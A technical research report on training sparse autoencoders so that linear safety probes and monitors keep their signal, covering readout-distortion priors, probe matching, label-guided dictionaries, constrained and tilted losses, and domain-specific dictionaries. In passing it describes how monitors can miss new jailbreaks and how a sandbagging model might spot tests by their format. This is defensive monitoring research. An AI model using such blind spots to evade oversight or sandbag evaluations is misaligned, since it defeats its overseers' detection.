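Some independent evidence supports this last explanation. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested their distance on 37 image networks by giving photographs random numerical labels. The distance predicted differences between ridge probes better than the older measures they compared, but in preliminary experiments it failed to predict performance when they switched to logistic regression. Most safety probes use logistic regression, so a low readout distortion is weaker evidence about them than the mathematics might suggest.

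### Building a prior from monitoring targets

A structured prior seems to be the most useful part of the method for safety, because it can give a known monitor more weight than the thousands of readouts nobody will use. Deshpande tested it only on synthetic data. The prior covered a small set of tasks, and the evaluation used new combinations of those tasks. Across ten runs, distortion on the new combinations was 25.3% lower than with ordinary dictionaries.

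However, the weight on the protected tasks hardly mattered. Deshpande varied it by a factor of 16, and the reduction stayed between 24% and 27%, with no sign of the threshold that the rank-limited theory predicts. A team therefore can't count on getting more protection by raising the weight. Perhaps there was no threshold because the dictionary uses different latents for each token, so it seldom has to drop one direction entirely to keep another.

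To build a prior for real monitors, a team would first collect groups of activations that contain both positive and negative examples of each property. If the monitor judges whole prompts, each row of $X$ can be the activation at the last token of a prompt. For monitor $j$, the target $y_j$ lists the labels of the examples in the group, shifted to average zero and scaled to length 1 so that common properties don't count more than rare ones. The prior is then

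$$\Sigma_y = \varepsilon I + \sum_j \omega_j\, y_j y_j^\top ,$$

where $\omega_j$ is the importance of monitor $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small weight on everything else. Putting this into the definition of readout distortion gives

$$D^2 = \varepsilon\,\|K_X-K_{\hat X}\|_F^2 + \sum_j \omega_j\,\|(K_X-K_{\hat X})\,y_j\|_2^2 .$$

So the loss is the isotropic one plus a separate penalty for each monitor. With 128 examples and $\varepsilon=1$, a harm target would have 1/128 of the total weight without its own penalty. Setting $\omega=32$ raises its share to 33/160, or about a fifth.

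The prior is a matrix over examples, so it is defined only for the group that supplied the labels. A group with no harmful prompts can't protect the harm readout, however large $\omega$ is, so the mix of examples in each group matters as much as the weights. The groups should include jailbreaks and harmless prompts that sound harmful, as DeepMind's training set does.

Unlike joint training of the dictionary and a classifier, this penalty refits the probe on each group and doesn't require any latent to represent the label. It also protects weighted sums of the listed targets, so a prior with separate targets for violence and fraud would give some protection to a monitor that scores a mixture of the two. A target perpendicular to all the listed ones gets only the weight $\varepsilon$, and with $\varepsilon=0$ damage to it wouldn't affect the loss.

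Harvey and colleagues suggest another kind of prior that doesn't require labels. They draw random targets that take similar values on similar inputs, and a parameter controls how smoothly the targets vary. For a monitor, a separate model could measure similarity by comparing the meanings of prompts. The random targets would then resemble plausible properties of text more than arbitrary labels do. Harvey and colleagues outline only the mathematics, and nobody seems to have used such a prior to train a dictionary.

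### Later work

Nobody seems to have replicated Deshpande's results. The closest later experiment is in Xiao and Wilson's *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), which studies the model's own final readout instead of probes. This readout is the matrix that turns the model's last activations into scores for each possible output, and it amplifies some directions much more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, a dictionary trained on the output scores weights errors along them 10,000 to 1. Xiao and Wilson remove this amplification before training, which changes the error weights without adding or removing information.

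They tested whether changing the loss is enough, using synthetic data with known features. They measured success by the average cosine similarity between the learned and true directions.

| Training | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|
| Amplified inputs, ordinary loss | 0.48 |
| Amplified inputs, loss corrected | 0.63 |
| Inputs and loss both corrected | 0.82 |

Correcting only the loss gave less than half of the improvement, because the encoder still received the distorted inputs. Deshpande's method also changes only the loss. If distorted inputs limit that method too, rescaling the activations before they reach the encoder might preserve more readouts than increasing $\gamma$ would.

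The correction helped only when the true features were sparse in the unamplified space. When Xiao and Wilson generated the features in the amplified space instead, removing the amplification lowered the similarity from 0.84 to 0.48. A team that reweights directions to protect a monitor could therefore make the dictionary worse at finding the model's real features.

They then trained dictionaries on three small language models, with three text-classification datasets and two sparsity levels for each. The corrected dictionaries reconstructed the unamplified activations better in all 18 settings and the output scores worse in 17. Better reconstruction again did not produce better detectors. For each class, they picked the single latent and the single input coordinate that best detected it. The input coordinates had the higher AUROC in all 18 settings, by up to 0.18.

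Another of their results suggests checking whether Deshpande's 11% reduction persists with longer training. In a smaller experiment with only six possible outputs, the corrected dictionary's advantage in explained variance fell from 0.0198 after 60 passes through the data to 0.0016 after 1,000, so most of the early advantage came from faster learning. Deshpande's ordinary dictionaries may also catch up with longer training, but nobody has tested this.

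Readout distortion depends on the size of the group, so values from groups of 64 and 256 tokens aren't comparable. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler related distance that compares $XX^\top$ with $\hat X\hat X^\top$ directly, without the ridge formula. It shows that the square of this distance can be estimated without bias from a limited sample, and that the estimation error doesn't grow with the dimension of the inputs. That would be convenient in a training loss, which is computed on small batches. But the distance would protect weak signals less than squared error or Deshpande's loss does, because the penalty for leaving out a direction would be $\sigma^4$. A direction with $\sigma^2=9$ would count 81 times as much as one with $\sigma^2=1$, compared with 9 times under squared error and 3.24 times under Deshpande's loss.

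## Can labelled safety examples be built into the loss?

Labels can enter a dictionary's loss in several ways, and experiments show that they make a labelled concept easier to find among the latents. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) raised the accuracy of the best single latent for toxic text from 69% to 78%. But nobody seems to have trained a dictionary on labels for harmful intent, deception or reward hacking, so it is unclear whether such a loss would have prevented the damage DeepMind measured in Gemma 2. The dictionary might also learn to produce the label itself instead of preserving the evidence in the activation.

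### Matching a probe's score

The simplest design starts with a probe that already works on raw activations and penalises the dictionary for changing its score:

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\beta\,(w\cdot x-w\cdot\hat x)^2 = e^\top(I+\beta\,ww^\top)\,e .$$

If $w$ has length 1, squared error along $w$ counts $1+\beta$ times as much as before, and squared error perpendicular to it counts the same. Only training the probe requires labels, so the dictionary can train on ordinary text.

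Small values of $\beta$ would be enough for the examples from the section on why training drops signals. There, a feature of strength $a$ got a latent if $a^2>\lambda$. If the feature lies along $w$, the condition becomes $(1+\beta)\,a^2>\lambda$. With $\lambda=2$, the weak feature with $a^2=1.44$ gets a latent once $\beta$ exceeds 0.39. For the signal made of 200 weak features, their average direction gets a latent once $\beta$ exceeds 0.56. The rare threat feature replaces the common one at a $\beta$ of about 3.1.

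However, this protects only one direction. Llorente-Saguer's two ways of combining tokens gave harm directions 73° apart, and both worked. A loss built from one of them weights error along the other by only $1+0.09\beta$. Someone with several probes can add a term for each, which gives the matrix $I+\sum_j\beta_j w_jw_j^\top$.

A dictionary can also match the probe's score without helping to explain it. Adding $(w\cdot e)\,w$ to the reconstruction restores the score exactly, but requires storing one extra number per token. An auditor would learn only the score from that number, and the monitor already provides the score. Similarly, the penalty lets the dictionary learn a latent that points along $w$.

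In the synthetic experiment from the previous section, Deshpande compared the structured prior with nearly this kind of loss, a squared error with extra weight on fixed task directions. The prior left 16.4% less distortion in the protected readouts than the weighted loss did. It also left 25.3% less than plain squared error, so the weighted loss must have improved on plain squared error by roughly 10%. The evaluation gave the prior an advantage because it used the same measure that the prior's loss minimises.

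### Training a classifier with the dictionary

The next design trains a new classifier together with the dictionary. Mairal, Bach and Ponce developed this approach in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (2010), long before anyone trained dictionaries on language models. The usual method was to learn a dictionary $D$ without labels and then fit a predictor to its sparse codes. They learned $D$ and the predictor's weights $W$ together:

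$$\min_{D,\,W}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,\,W,\,\alpha^*(x,D))\big]+\tfrac{\nu}{2}\|W\|_F^2 .$$

Here $\alpha^*(x,D)$ is the sparse code of $x$, $\ell$ is the prediction loss, and the last term keeps the weights small. Computing the code means solving an optimisation problem for each input, but Mairal and colleagues showed that the loss still has a usable gradient under mild assumptions, as *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) recounts. *Multimodal Task-Driven Dictionary Learning for Image Classification* (2015) reports that the method gives better results than unsupervised dictionaries.

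In this loss, reconstruction matters only for computing the code. *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* also notes that supervised dictionaries have not needed more directions than the signal has dimensions. That makes sense if a dictionary has to represent only what one task needs, but an auditor wants the rest of the activation too. A version for language models would therefore keep the usual terms:

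$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda S(z)+\beta\,\ell(y,\;v\cdot r+c), \qquad r=\hat x \;\text{ or }\; r=z .$$

The choice of $r$ determines where the loss preserves the safety signal. With a classifier on the reconstruction $\hat x$, the signal has to survive reconstruction. With a classifier on the code $z$, it only has to be present in the code, so a linear probe on $\hat x$ may still miss it.

A classification loss also stops preserving a signal once the classifier has enough other evidence. Suppose the harmful training prompts contain both violent vocabulary and a weaker sign of intent. If the classifier can label them confidently and correctly from the vocabulary alone, the loss is already close to zero, and the dictionary can drop the sign of intent with almost no increase in the loss. A new jailbreak without violent words would then get past the monitor. Probe matching is less vulnerable to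 this because it penalises changes in the probe's score even when the classification stays the same.

Putting too much weight on the labels risks overfitting. *On Nonparametric Guidance for Learning Autoencoder Representations* (2011) cites earlier work in which mild supervision helped, but training on labels alone could lead to overfitting.

### ClassifSAE and AdaptiveK

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, applied joint training to language models that had been adapted to classify text. Their method, ClassifSAE, sets aside a small group of latents, $z_{\text{class}}$, and trains a classifier $g$ on this group alone:

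$$\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TopK}}+\lambda_2\,\text{CE}\big(g(z_{\text{class}}),\,\hat y\big)+\lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} .$$

The first term is the usual TopK loss, and CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. The last term penalises any latent that is active on more than a set share of the inputs (10% in the experiments). The label $\hat y$ is the language model's prediction, whether or not it is correct, so the dictionary learns to keep the information the model uses to make that prediction.

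To test this, Le Bail and colleagues rebuilt the model's activation from about 20 latents, passed it through the remaining layers, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. The table gives averages over four tasks (news topics, film reviews, sentiment and offensive language). The last column shows independent component analysis (ICA), an older method that uses neither labels nor a sparsity constraint.

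| Model | Plain TopK | ClassifSAE | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (110M) | 97.4% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3 (304M) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Pythia (410M) | 95.5% | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| Pythia (1B) | 98.1% | 95.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 94.5% | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-Instruct (7B) | 91.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Llama-Instruct (8B) | 88.9% | 96.4% | 93.6% |

ClassifSAE did better than the plain dictionary on five of the seven models, with the largest gains on the three largest models. The test doesn't use the classifier $g$, so ClassifSAE can't do well on it just by storing the label in a form that only $g$ can read. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that joint training preserves what the model itself uses. But ICA did even better on six of the seven models, so much of what the plain dictionary loses is probably due to sparsity.

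ClassifSAE trains quickly because training never runs the language model's later layers. On Llama-Instruct, it took 14 minutes, compared with 84 minutes for the best competing method, HI-Concept. However, it learns only from examples of one task, and its activations come from near the end of the model, where the decision is mostly made. A general-purpose dictionary at a middle layer would have to represent many other signals with the same latents.

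Another recent method, AdaptiveK (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2026), uses supervision to set how many latents each input gets. According to Deshpande, it does this with a supervised probe that estimates how complex the input is. Using more latents on complex prompts could preserve weak signals, but the supervision doesn't specify which signals the dictionary should keep.

### Reserving latents for labels

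A dictionary can also reserve one latent for each labelled concept. In Guided SAE, the method of Härle and colleagues, every latent has a value between 0 and 1. The loss adds a penalty when a reserved latent $f_i$ disagrees with its label $y_i$:

$$\frac{\|x-\hat x\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[y_i\log f_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-f_i)\big].$$

The sum runs over the $m$ labelled concepts. If a label exists only for a whole text, as with toxicity, every token in the text gets that label.

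The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and three datasets, covering toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information. The table gives the accuracy of the best single latent for each dataset. The last column, calculated from the paper's isolation scores, gives the accuracy of the next-best latent.

| Concept | Plain dictionary | Guided SAE | Guided SAE without its top latent |
|---|---|---|---|
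| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Private information (average) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Toxicity improved least, which Härle and colleagues suggest may be because it covers several different things, such as hate speech and profanity. The next-best latent after the reserved one still detected toxicity slightly better than the plain dictionary's best latent. The concept is still spread over unlabelled latents, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a text is harmless just because the reserved latent is inactive.

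These numbers don't show that the dictionary preserved more of the toxicity signal. Apart from the TopK step, a reserved latent computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and squashes it to between 0 and 1. Training it on labels is therefore logistic regression on $x$, and the latent should do about as well as a separate linear probe trained on the same tokens. The label term also has no direct effect on the decoder, so a reserved latent can be accurate while $\hat x$ loses much of the signal. A comparison with probes on $x$ and $\hat x$ would show how much survives.

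The dictionaries were also far less sparse than most, with 2,048 of 24,576 latents active per token, compared with about 31 active in Deshpande's. A dictionary with so many active latents is less likely to drop weak signals.

Fine-tuning can also add the labels to an existing dictionary. For toxicity, this gave an accuracy of 0.83, compared with 0.79 when the labels were in the loss from the start. With the 24 privacy labels, accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.76, but squared error quadrupled and a next-token score, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.991 to 0.897. Across their experiments, Härle and colleagues found that more weight on the labels made concepts easier to interpret but slightly worsened reconstruction.

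*AlignSAE* (2025) trains on reconstruction alone for 100 passes through the data, then adds the labels for another 500. It reserves six latents for different types of question, and its loss treats their values as probabilities that add up to 1. This suits mutually exclusive categories but would suit safety labels badly, because a request can involve both fraud and violence, or neither. The separate yes-or-no labels in Guided SAE can represent all these cases.

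### Safety dictionaries without labels in the loss

Several recent methods use dictionaries for safety but leave the labels out of the dictionary's loss. *NExT-Guard* (2026) monitors text as the model generates it, using dictionaries trained only to reconstruct activations. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses the standard reconstruction loss with an L1 penalty.

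In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score responses when developers train a chat model. They trained a dictionary on 100 million tokens of general text, then fine-tuned it on responses that people had compared for safety. Both stages trained it only for reconstruction. They then used the labels to find latents whose activity differed between preferred and rejected responses, and kept 32. If reconstruction had dropped a safety signal, this search couldn't have recovered it.

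*Safe Transformer* (2026) trains on a safe-or-unsafe label, but it inserts a new component into the language model. A later stage teaches the model to generate text according to this "safety bit". This could be useful for controlling a model, but it doesn't show what a dictionary preserves of an unaltered model.

Guided SAE, with its toxicity latent, seems to come closest to a tested dictionary with a safety label in its loss. ClassifSAE's tasks also include offensive language, but its labels are the model's own predictions.

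### A limit for each monitor

All these losses add up penalties, so a large improvement on one monitor can hide serious damage to another. A constrained loss sets a separate limit for each monitor instead. Let $\Delta_j$ be the excess risk that the dictionary causes for monitor $j$. The training problem is then

$$\min\;\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_0\le k,\qquad \Delta_j\le\tau_j\;\text{ for every } j,$$

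where $\tau_j$ is the loss that the developer will accept for monitor $j$. A standard way to solve such problems is to give each limit a multiplier $\mu_j$, add $\sum_j\mu_j(\Delta_j-\tau_j)$ to the loss, and update the multipliers during training:

$$\mu_j\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\mu_j+\eta\,(\Delta_j-\tau_j)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the updates. Suppose every monitor has a tolerance of 0.02 bits and $\eta=1$. If a monitor is losing 0.10 bits, each step raises its multiplier by 0.08, which gives its errors more weight in the training loss. If a monitor is losing 0.01 bits, each step lowers its multiplier by 0.01 until it reaches zero, so the dictionary stops using capacity to protect it further. If a multiplier keeps growing, the tolerance is probably impossible to meet with $k$ latents, and the developer has to allow more latents or raise the tolerance.

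Nobody seems to have trained a dictionary this way. Deshpande's 1% cap on the rise in NMSE was a similar limit, applied by hand.

The main difficulty is measuring $\Delta_j$ precisely enough. If a monitor catches 90% of harmful prompts in a sample of 100, the standard error of that rate is 3 percentage points, which is too large to confirm a tolerance of one point. Using the same prompts for $x$ and $\hat x$ helps, but rare harms will still need many labelled examples. The examples that set the multipliers should be separate from those that train the dictionary. Otherwise, the dictionary could meet the limits by memorising those examples.

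### When the encoder works out the label itself

A dictionary's encoder is much more flexible than a linear probe, with about 12.6 million weights in the GPT-2 example. If the loss rewards correct labels, the encoder may combine clues that the model never combined, or memorise the training prompts. The resulting latent could still be a useful detector, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as evidence that the model had represented the request as harmful.

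One test for memorisation is to train another dictionary with the labels shuffled among the prompts. If a classifier on its latents predicts these meaningless labels on the training prompts much better than a probe on $x$ does, the encoder is memorising. Deshpande's synthetic experiment similarly shuffled the prior's targets as a control. The real prior left only 14.1% less distortion than the shuffled one, so the shuffled prior beat plain squared error by about 13%, or half the real prior's advantage. Any benefit from labels should therefore be measured against both a shuffled control and an ordinary dictionary.

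Shuffling doesn't reveal an encoder that has learned a real rule the model doesn't use. One test for this is to subtract the labelled latent's contribution from the raw activation and see whether the raw probe's classification or the model's response changes. In the reward-hacking experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the latents chosen to reproduce the probe's score hardly changed the probe's classifications on raw activations.

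Another way to reduce the problem is to replace the label with the probability predicted by a probe on $x$. The loss then doesn't reward the encoder for being more accurate than the probe.

### When the loss preserves a false cue

Probe matching preserves the probe's mistakes along with its useful signal. Suppose $w=0.8h+0.6p$, where $h$ is a direction for harm and $p$, perpendicular to it, is a direction for final punctuation. The loss then adds weight to errors in punctuation as well as in harm. These errors can also cancel. If the dictionary understates harm by 0.6 and overstates punctuation by 0.8, the probe's score doesn't change, so there is no extra penalty.

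One can test for false cues by changing how a request is presented without changing the request itself. Mei and Ma (2026) did this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* by adding irrelevant context, putting prompts in a format wrapper, or making small edits to wording and punctuation. In all 27 dictionaries they tested, context and wrappers caused larger consistent changes in the latents than small edits did.

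They then trained safety classifiers on the latents of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B and applied them unchanged to the rewritten prompts. For each prompt, they used five rewrites to find the latents that kept changing in the same direction, then tested those latents on ten other rewrites. On Gemma, these latents contributed 11 times as much to changes in the classifier's score as other latents with similar classifier weights, and on Llama 17 times as much. A latent with a modest weight can move the score a lot if a wrapper changes it strongly, so looking for large weights is a poor way to find false cues.

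To test a dictionary trained on labels, the monitor should score the same rewritten prompts using $x$, the ordinary reconstruction and the new reconstruction. If the new loss widens the gap between harmful and benign prompts but increases the score's sensitivity to wrappers by as much, the dictionary has probably preserved information about the wrapper as well as about harm.

### When the gain disappears on new prompts

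DeepMind's harmful-intent probes worked almost perfectly on reconstructions of familiar kinds of prompt, so a label loss has little to improve there. The useful test is to leave whole sources, jailbreaks or kinds of harm out of both the dictionary's loss and the probe's training data, then use the omitted prompts to compare dictionaries trained with and without labels. The two dictionaries should have the same L0 and starting weights, and similar NMSE. A third dictionary, fine-tuned on the same training prompts without labels, would also help, since some of the gain may come from training on relevant text rather than from the labels.

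Randomly splitting the examples into training and test sets isn't enough. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that one of their earlier test sets repeated requests from the training data, and that its prompts contained item numbers correlated with the labels. In a new study, they corrected the numbering and kept all versions of a request on the same side of the split. On data from an outside source, their probes for harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies. Even probes on raw activations can therefore be well short of perfect on new data, so a dictionary should be compared with their performance on that data.

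### Harmful requests or unsafe responses?

A team also has to decide whether the label describes the request or the response. Most safety experiments so far have labelled the request, but a model can recognise a harmful request and refuse it. In an example from Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe for harmful requests correctly scored this example high (0.998), and a probe for unsafe responses correctly scored it low (0.069).

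In the original comparison, probes for harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.98 at detecting such requests but only 0.83 at predicting unsafe responses. Even 0.83 may overstate how much information such a probe contains about the response. Suppose half of all requests are harmful and the model complies with half of those. A score that perfectly detects harmful requests but contains no information about which of them the model will comply with would also have an AUROC of 0.83 at predicting unsafe responses. Among harmful requests alone, its AUROC would be 0.5.

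Probes trained directly on the model's responses did much better. They predicted unsafe responses from the last token of the prompt alone, with an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama, 0.938 on Gemma, 0.899 on Mistral and 0.889 on Qwen3. When only harmful requests were included, the AUROC for Llama was still 0.973. So the activation can contain a strong signal about what the model will do, separate from how harmful the request is.

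A dictionary trained only on request labels could drop information about whether the response is harmful without any penalty from its label term. Training only on response labels has the opposite problem. A refused harmful request counts as safe, so the label term does less to preserve the signs of harm in the request. A team that needs to monitor both requests and responses should therefore include both labels as separate targets. It should also test how well the dictionary's features predict the response label among harmful requests, where the request label is always the same.

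Response labels are harder to get right. Li and colleagues used other language models as judges to label responses. In a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), agreement between judges was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In a test with different personas, response length alone predicted the label on Llama with an AUROC of 0.995. A dictionary trained on such labels could preserve a signal for response length. Response labels also apply to only one version of a model, so developers would have to collect them again whenever further training changes what the model refuses.

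## How can a dictionary keep signals of threats nobody listed?

The priors and label losses described in the last two sections protect only what someone thought to include, and weighting all readouts equally gives each one little protection. Several methods try to keep signals of new forms of deception or sabotage without labels for them, but each method assumes something about what the new threat will look like.

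### What a declared objective discards

A weighted loss can make a network drop less important features completely. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a tiny network trained to compress 32 artificial features into 8 numbers and reconstruct them, with each feature counting 90% as much in the loss as the one before. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the other 10, although the most important of those 10 still counted about a tenth as much as the first feature. A threat missing from a list of monitors might count for much less than that.

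Reward models provide more realistic evidence. They can learn to reward irrelevant features of a response, and the chat model in training then exploits those features. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues) tried to prevent this with an information bottleneck, which compresses the reward model's internal representation while trying to keep what predicts people's preferences. *Compression at a Cost* (Liu and Shukla) trained bottlenecked reward models on safety preferences, then used dictionaries trained on the representations just before and just after the bottleneck to see what survived. The irrelevant features disappeared completely, but the safety-relevant ones also weakened. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, standard models had a higher average score than the best bottlenecked version.

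So compression for a declared safety objective weakened some of the safety features and made the model worse at other things. The feature counts are uncertain because two dictionaries can learn different latents even from the same activations, so a feature might seem to vanish at the bottleneck only because the second dictionary failed to learn it.

### Minimising the worst loss

Instead of the average loss over all tasks, training can minimise the largest loss on any one of them.

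Suppose we have 2 bits to encode two independent signals, each normally distributed with variance 1. One monitor reads the first signal and handles nine times as many requests as the other, which reads the second. The average error therefore gives the first signal's error a weight of 0.9 and the second's a weight of 0.1. As before, each bit used on a signal cuts its squared error to a quarter.

| Loss to minimise | Bits for each signal | Error in first | Error in second | Weighted average |
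|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.79 and 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Worst task | 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The worst-task loss lowers the second monitor's error but raises the first's. It also guarantees that the average error can't exceed 0.25 if the mix of requests changes. But neither loss assigns any bits to a third signal that the monitors don't read.

The loss for each task should be the excess risk, not the raw prediction loss. Otherwise, training would keep allocating dictionary capacity to monitors with noisy labels, whose loss stays high whatever the dictionary learns.

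Putting every linear readout on the list and minimising the worst distortion would still favour strong directions, as minimising the equally weighted average does. In the notation of the section on readouts, the largest distortion of any target of length 1 is the largest eigenvalue of $(K_X-K_{\hat X})^2$. If a reconstruction can use only $r$ fixed directions, the lowest possible value of this eigenvalue is $q_{r+1}^2$, and keeping the $r$ strongest directions achieves it.

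### Tilting the loss towards bad reconstructions

A tilted loss applies the worst-case idea to examples instead of tasks, so it doesn't need a list. With $L_i$ as the ordinary dictionary loss on example $i$ in a batch of $N$, it is

$$\tilde L_t=\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{tL_i}\Big).$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. In between, each example's weight in the training gradient is proportional to $e^{tL_i}$. If 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 5, the high-loss token gets 1% of the weight under an ordinary average, 36% with $t=1$ and 97% with $t=2$.

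Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, used this loss to help dictionaries learn rare concepts. They first tried it with a 64-latent dictionary on a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, setting $t=10^9$. With $t$ that large, each training step uses almost only the worst example in the batch. The tilted dictionary had a lower maximum error than an ordinary one and reconstructed rare tokens better, but its average error was slightly higher.

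They then fine-tuned a dictionary for Gemma 2B on physics text. With more tilt, rare tokens made up a larger share of the tokens the latents represented. But they scaled this measure separately for each dictionary, so the share could rise without the dictionary representing more rare tokens in total. The tilted dictionaries' latents were also easier to describe in words than those of ordinarily fine-tuned dictionaries. At typical sparsity levels, both kinds of dictionary had about the same effect on the model's next-token predictions.

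The tilt responds to a token's total error, so it is poorly suited to preserving weak signals. For example, if an activation has a squared length of 800 and a typical squared error of 80, and $t=0.1$, losing a strong threat feature with $a^2=25$ raises the token's weight in training 12-fold. Losing the weak feature from earlier, with $a^2=1.44$, raises it by only 15%. A harmless token with odd formatting and a squared error of 150 gets about 1,100 times the usual weight. A tilted loss can therefore help with an unlisted threat only if the threat occurs in the training text and the dictionary reconstructs it unusually badly. Muhamed and colleagues also warn that large tilts can make training unstable and slow.

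### Dictionaries for one domain

Choosing the training text is a more direct way to make a rare feature common. Muhamed and colleagues started with a 9,200-token sample of physics text, retrieved 13.9 million related tokens from a web corpus, and fine-tuned a dictionary on them. At the same L0, this dictionary disturbed the model's predictions on physics text less than one fine-tuned on the whole corpus. Retrieving documents by keyword gave poor results on physics text in a different format, while retrieving them by meaning worked better. Training repeatedly on the original sample also improved results on similar text but made them worse on the other format.

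Their best-known result comes from a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They removed latents related to gender and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy was 76.0% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with specialised ones, using only five biographies as the starting sample for retrieval. This gain came from the specialised data, not from the tilt. It nearly disappeared when they retrained the classifier after removing the latents, with accuracy at 89.0% for general dictionaries and 89.5% for specialised ones.

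Later work confirms that specialised dictionaries reconstruct their own domain better. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical text. At the same sparsity, these explained 15% to 20% more variance on medical text than the Gemma Scope dictionaries. But adapting a dictionary to one domain can make it perform much worse on others, as Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) found in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* when they adapted a Qwen-2.5-7B dictionary to United Nations debates.

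| Dictionary | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.719 | 0.695 |
| Fully fine-tuned on debates | 0.515 | 0.850 |
| Original plus new latents | 0.716 | 0.774 |
| Original plus second dictionary | 0.719 | 0.774 |

The last row is the paper's own method, which leaves the original dictionary unchanged and trains a second one, with 1,024 latents and about five active per token, to predict the first one's error term $e$ from $x$. The sum of the two outputs is the new reconstruction. On Russian text, where the original did badly, explained variance rose from 0.455 to 0.725. Three such additions, for chemistry, Russian and UN debates, worked together with little loss on general text. But adding 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the old dictionary and training only those did almost as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from new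 latents and relevant text. Training on the error term mainly avoids a small loss on other text.

This approach could appeal to safety teams because they can choose a domain without having to specify the threat. For example, a second dictionary trained on transcripts of coding agents might learn signs of a kind of cheating nobody has described, as long as some of the transcripts contain it. None of these experiments tested that. The extra latents might also represent something other than what the team had in mind. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) selected a dictionary's training text by reward to study good and bad reasoning, but the resulting features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete.

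### Defining tasks by what they can ignore

Listing what future monitors won't need may be easier than listing what they will. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) developed this idea for images. The designer declares some inputs equivalent, such as a photograph and a slightly brighter copy. The protected family then contains every task whose answer probabilities are the same for equivalent inputs, including tasks nobody has thought of.

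To measure the damage to the whole family, they use the worst excess risk of any task in it. One task is always the hardest, namely to identify which group of equivalent inputs $X$ belongs to. Call that group $M(X)$. A message $Z$ that lets a receiver predict $M(X)$ well is good enough for every task in the family, and the minimum rate for a worst excess risk of $\delta$ bits is

$$R(\delta)=H(M(X))-\delta .$$

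For example, a record of 128 fair coin flips takes 128 bits. If no future task depends on the order of the flips, the number of heads is enough, and that takes only about 4.5 bits.

Dubois and colleagues also built a compressor for photographs from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, so the compressor kept roughly what a caption would mention. It stored ImageNet photographs in less than a thousandth of the space of the JPEG files. A classifier working from the compressed versions was 76.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for a strong classifier working from the original images.

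The equivalent for a dictionary would be to rewrite a prompt in ways that shouldn't matter, encode the activation $x^+$ of the rewritten prompt, and ask for the original activation back:

$$\|x-\hat x(x^+)\|_2^2+\lambda S(z).$$

This would discourage the dictionary from spending latents on wrappers and punctuation, which would leave more for everything else.

The theorem's guarantee can be too weak to be useful for a sparse code. Suppose the distinctions that matter take 1,000 bits per token. Deshpande's dictionaries can send at most about 651 bits, so the worst excess risk in the family is at least 349 bits. A yes-or-no monitor for a property present half the time can't lose more than 1 bit, so a bound of 349 bits doesn't limit its loss any further. The guarantee becomes useful only when the code keeps almost all the information in $M(X)$. The guarantee also applies to the best possible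 predictor, which may not be linear.

Training a dictionary to ignore certain information can remove the signal of a threat. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms on tests may recognise them by their format, so a dictionary trained to ignore formatting could lose the cue that triggers this behaviour. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method permanently loses information, which is a problem if the tasks change, and suggest keeping a copy of the original.

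### Keeping the error term

A monitoring system can keep an exact copy of the activation $x$ by storing the error term $e$ beside the sparse code, because $x=\hat x+e$. Someone who discovers a new threat later can then train a probe on the stored activations. This is the only option here whose guarantee assumes nothing about the threat except that the original activation contains a signal of it.

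The drawback is that $e$ is another long vector with no latents to explain it. An auditor can still check how much of a probe's score comes from $e$. If most of it does, as with the reward-hacking probe, harmless-looking latents are no reason to dismiss the alarm.

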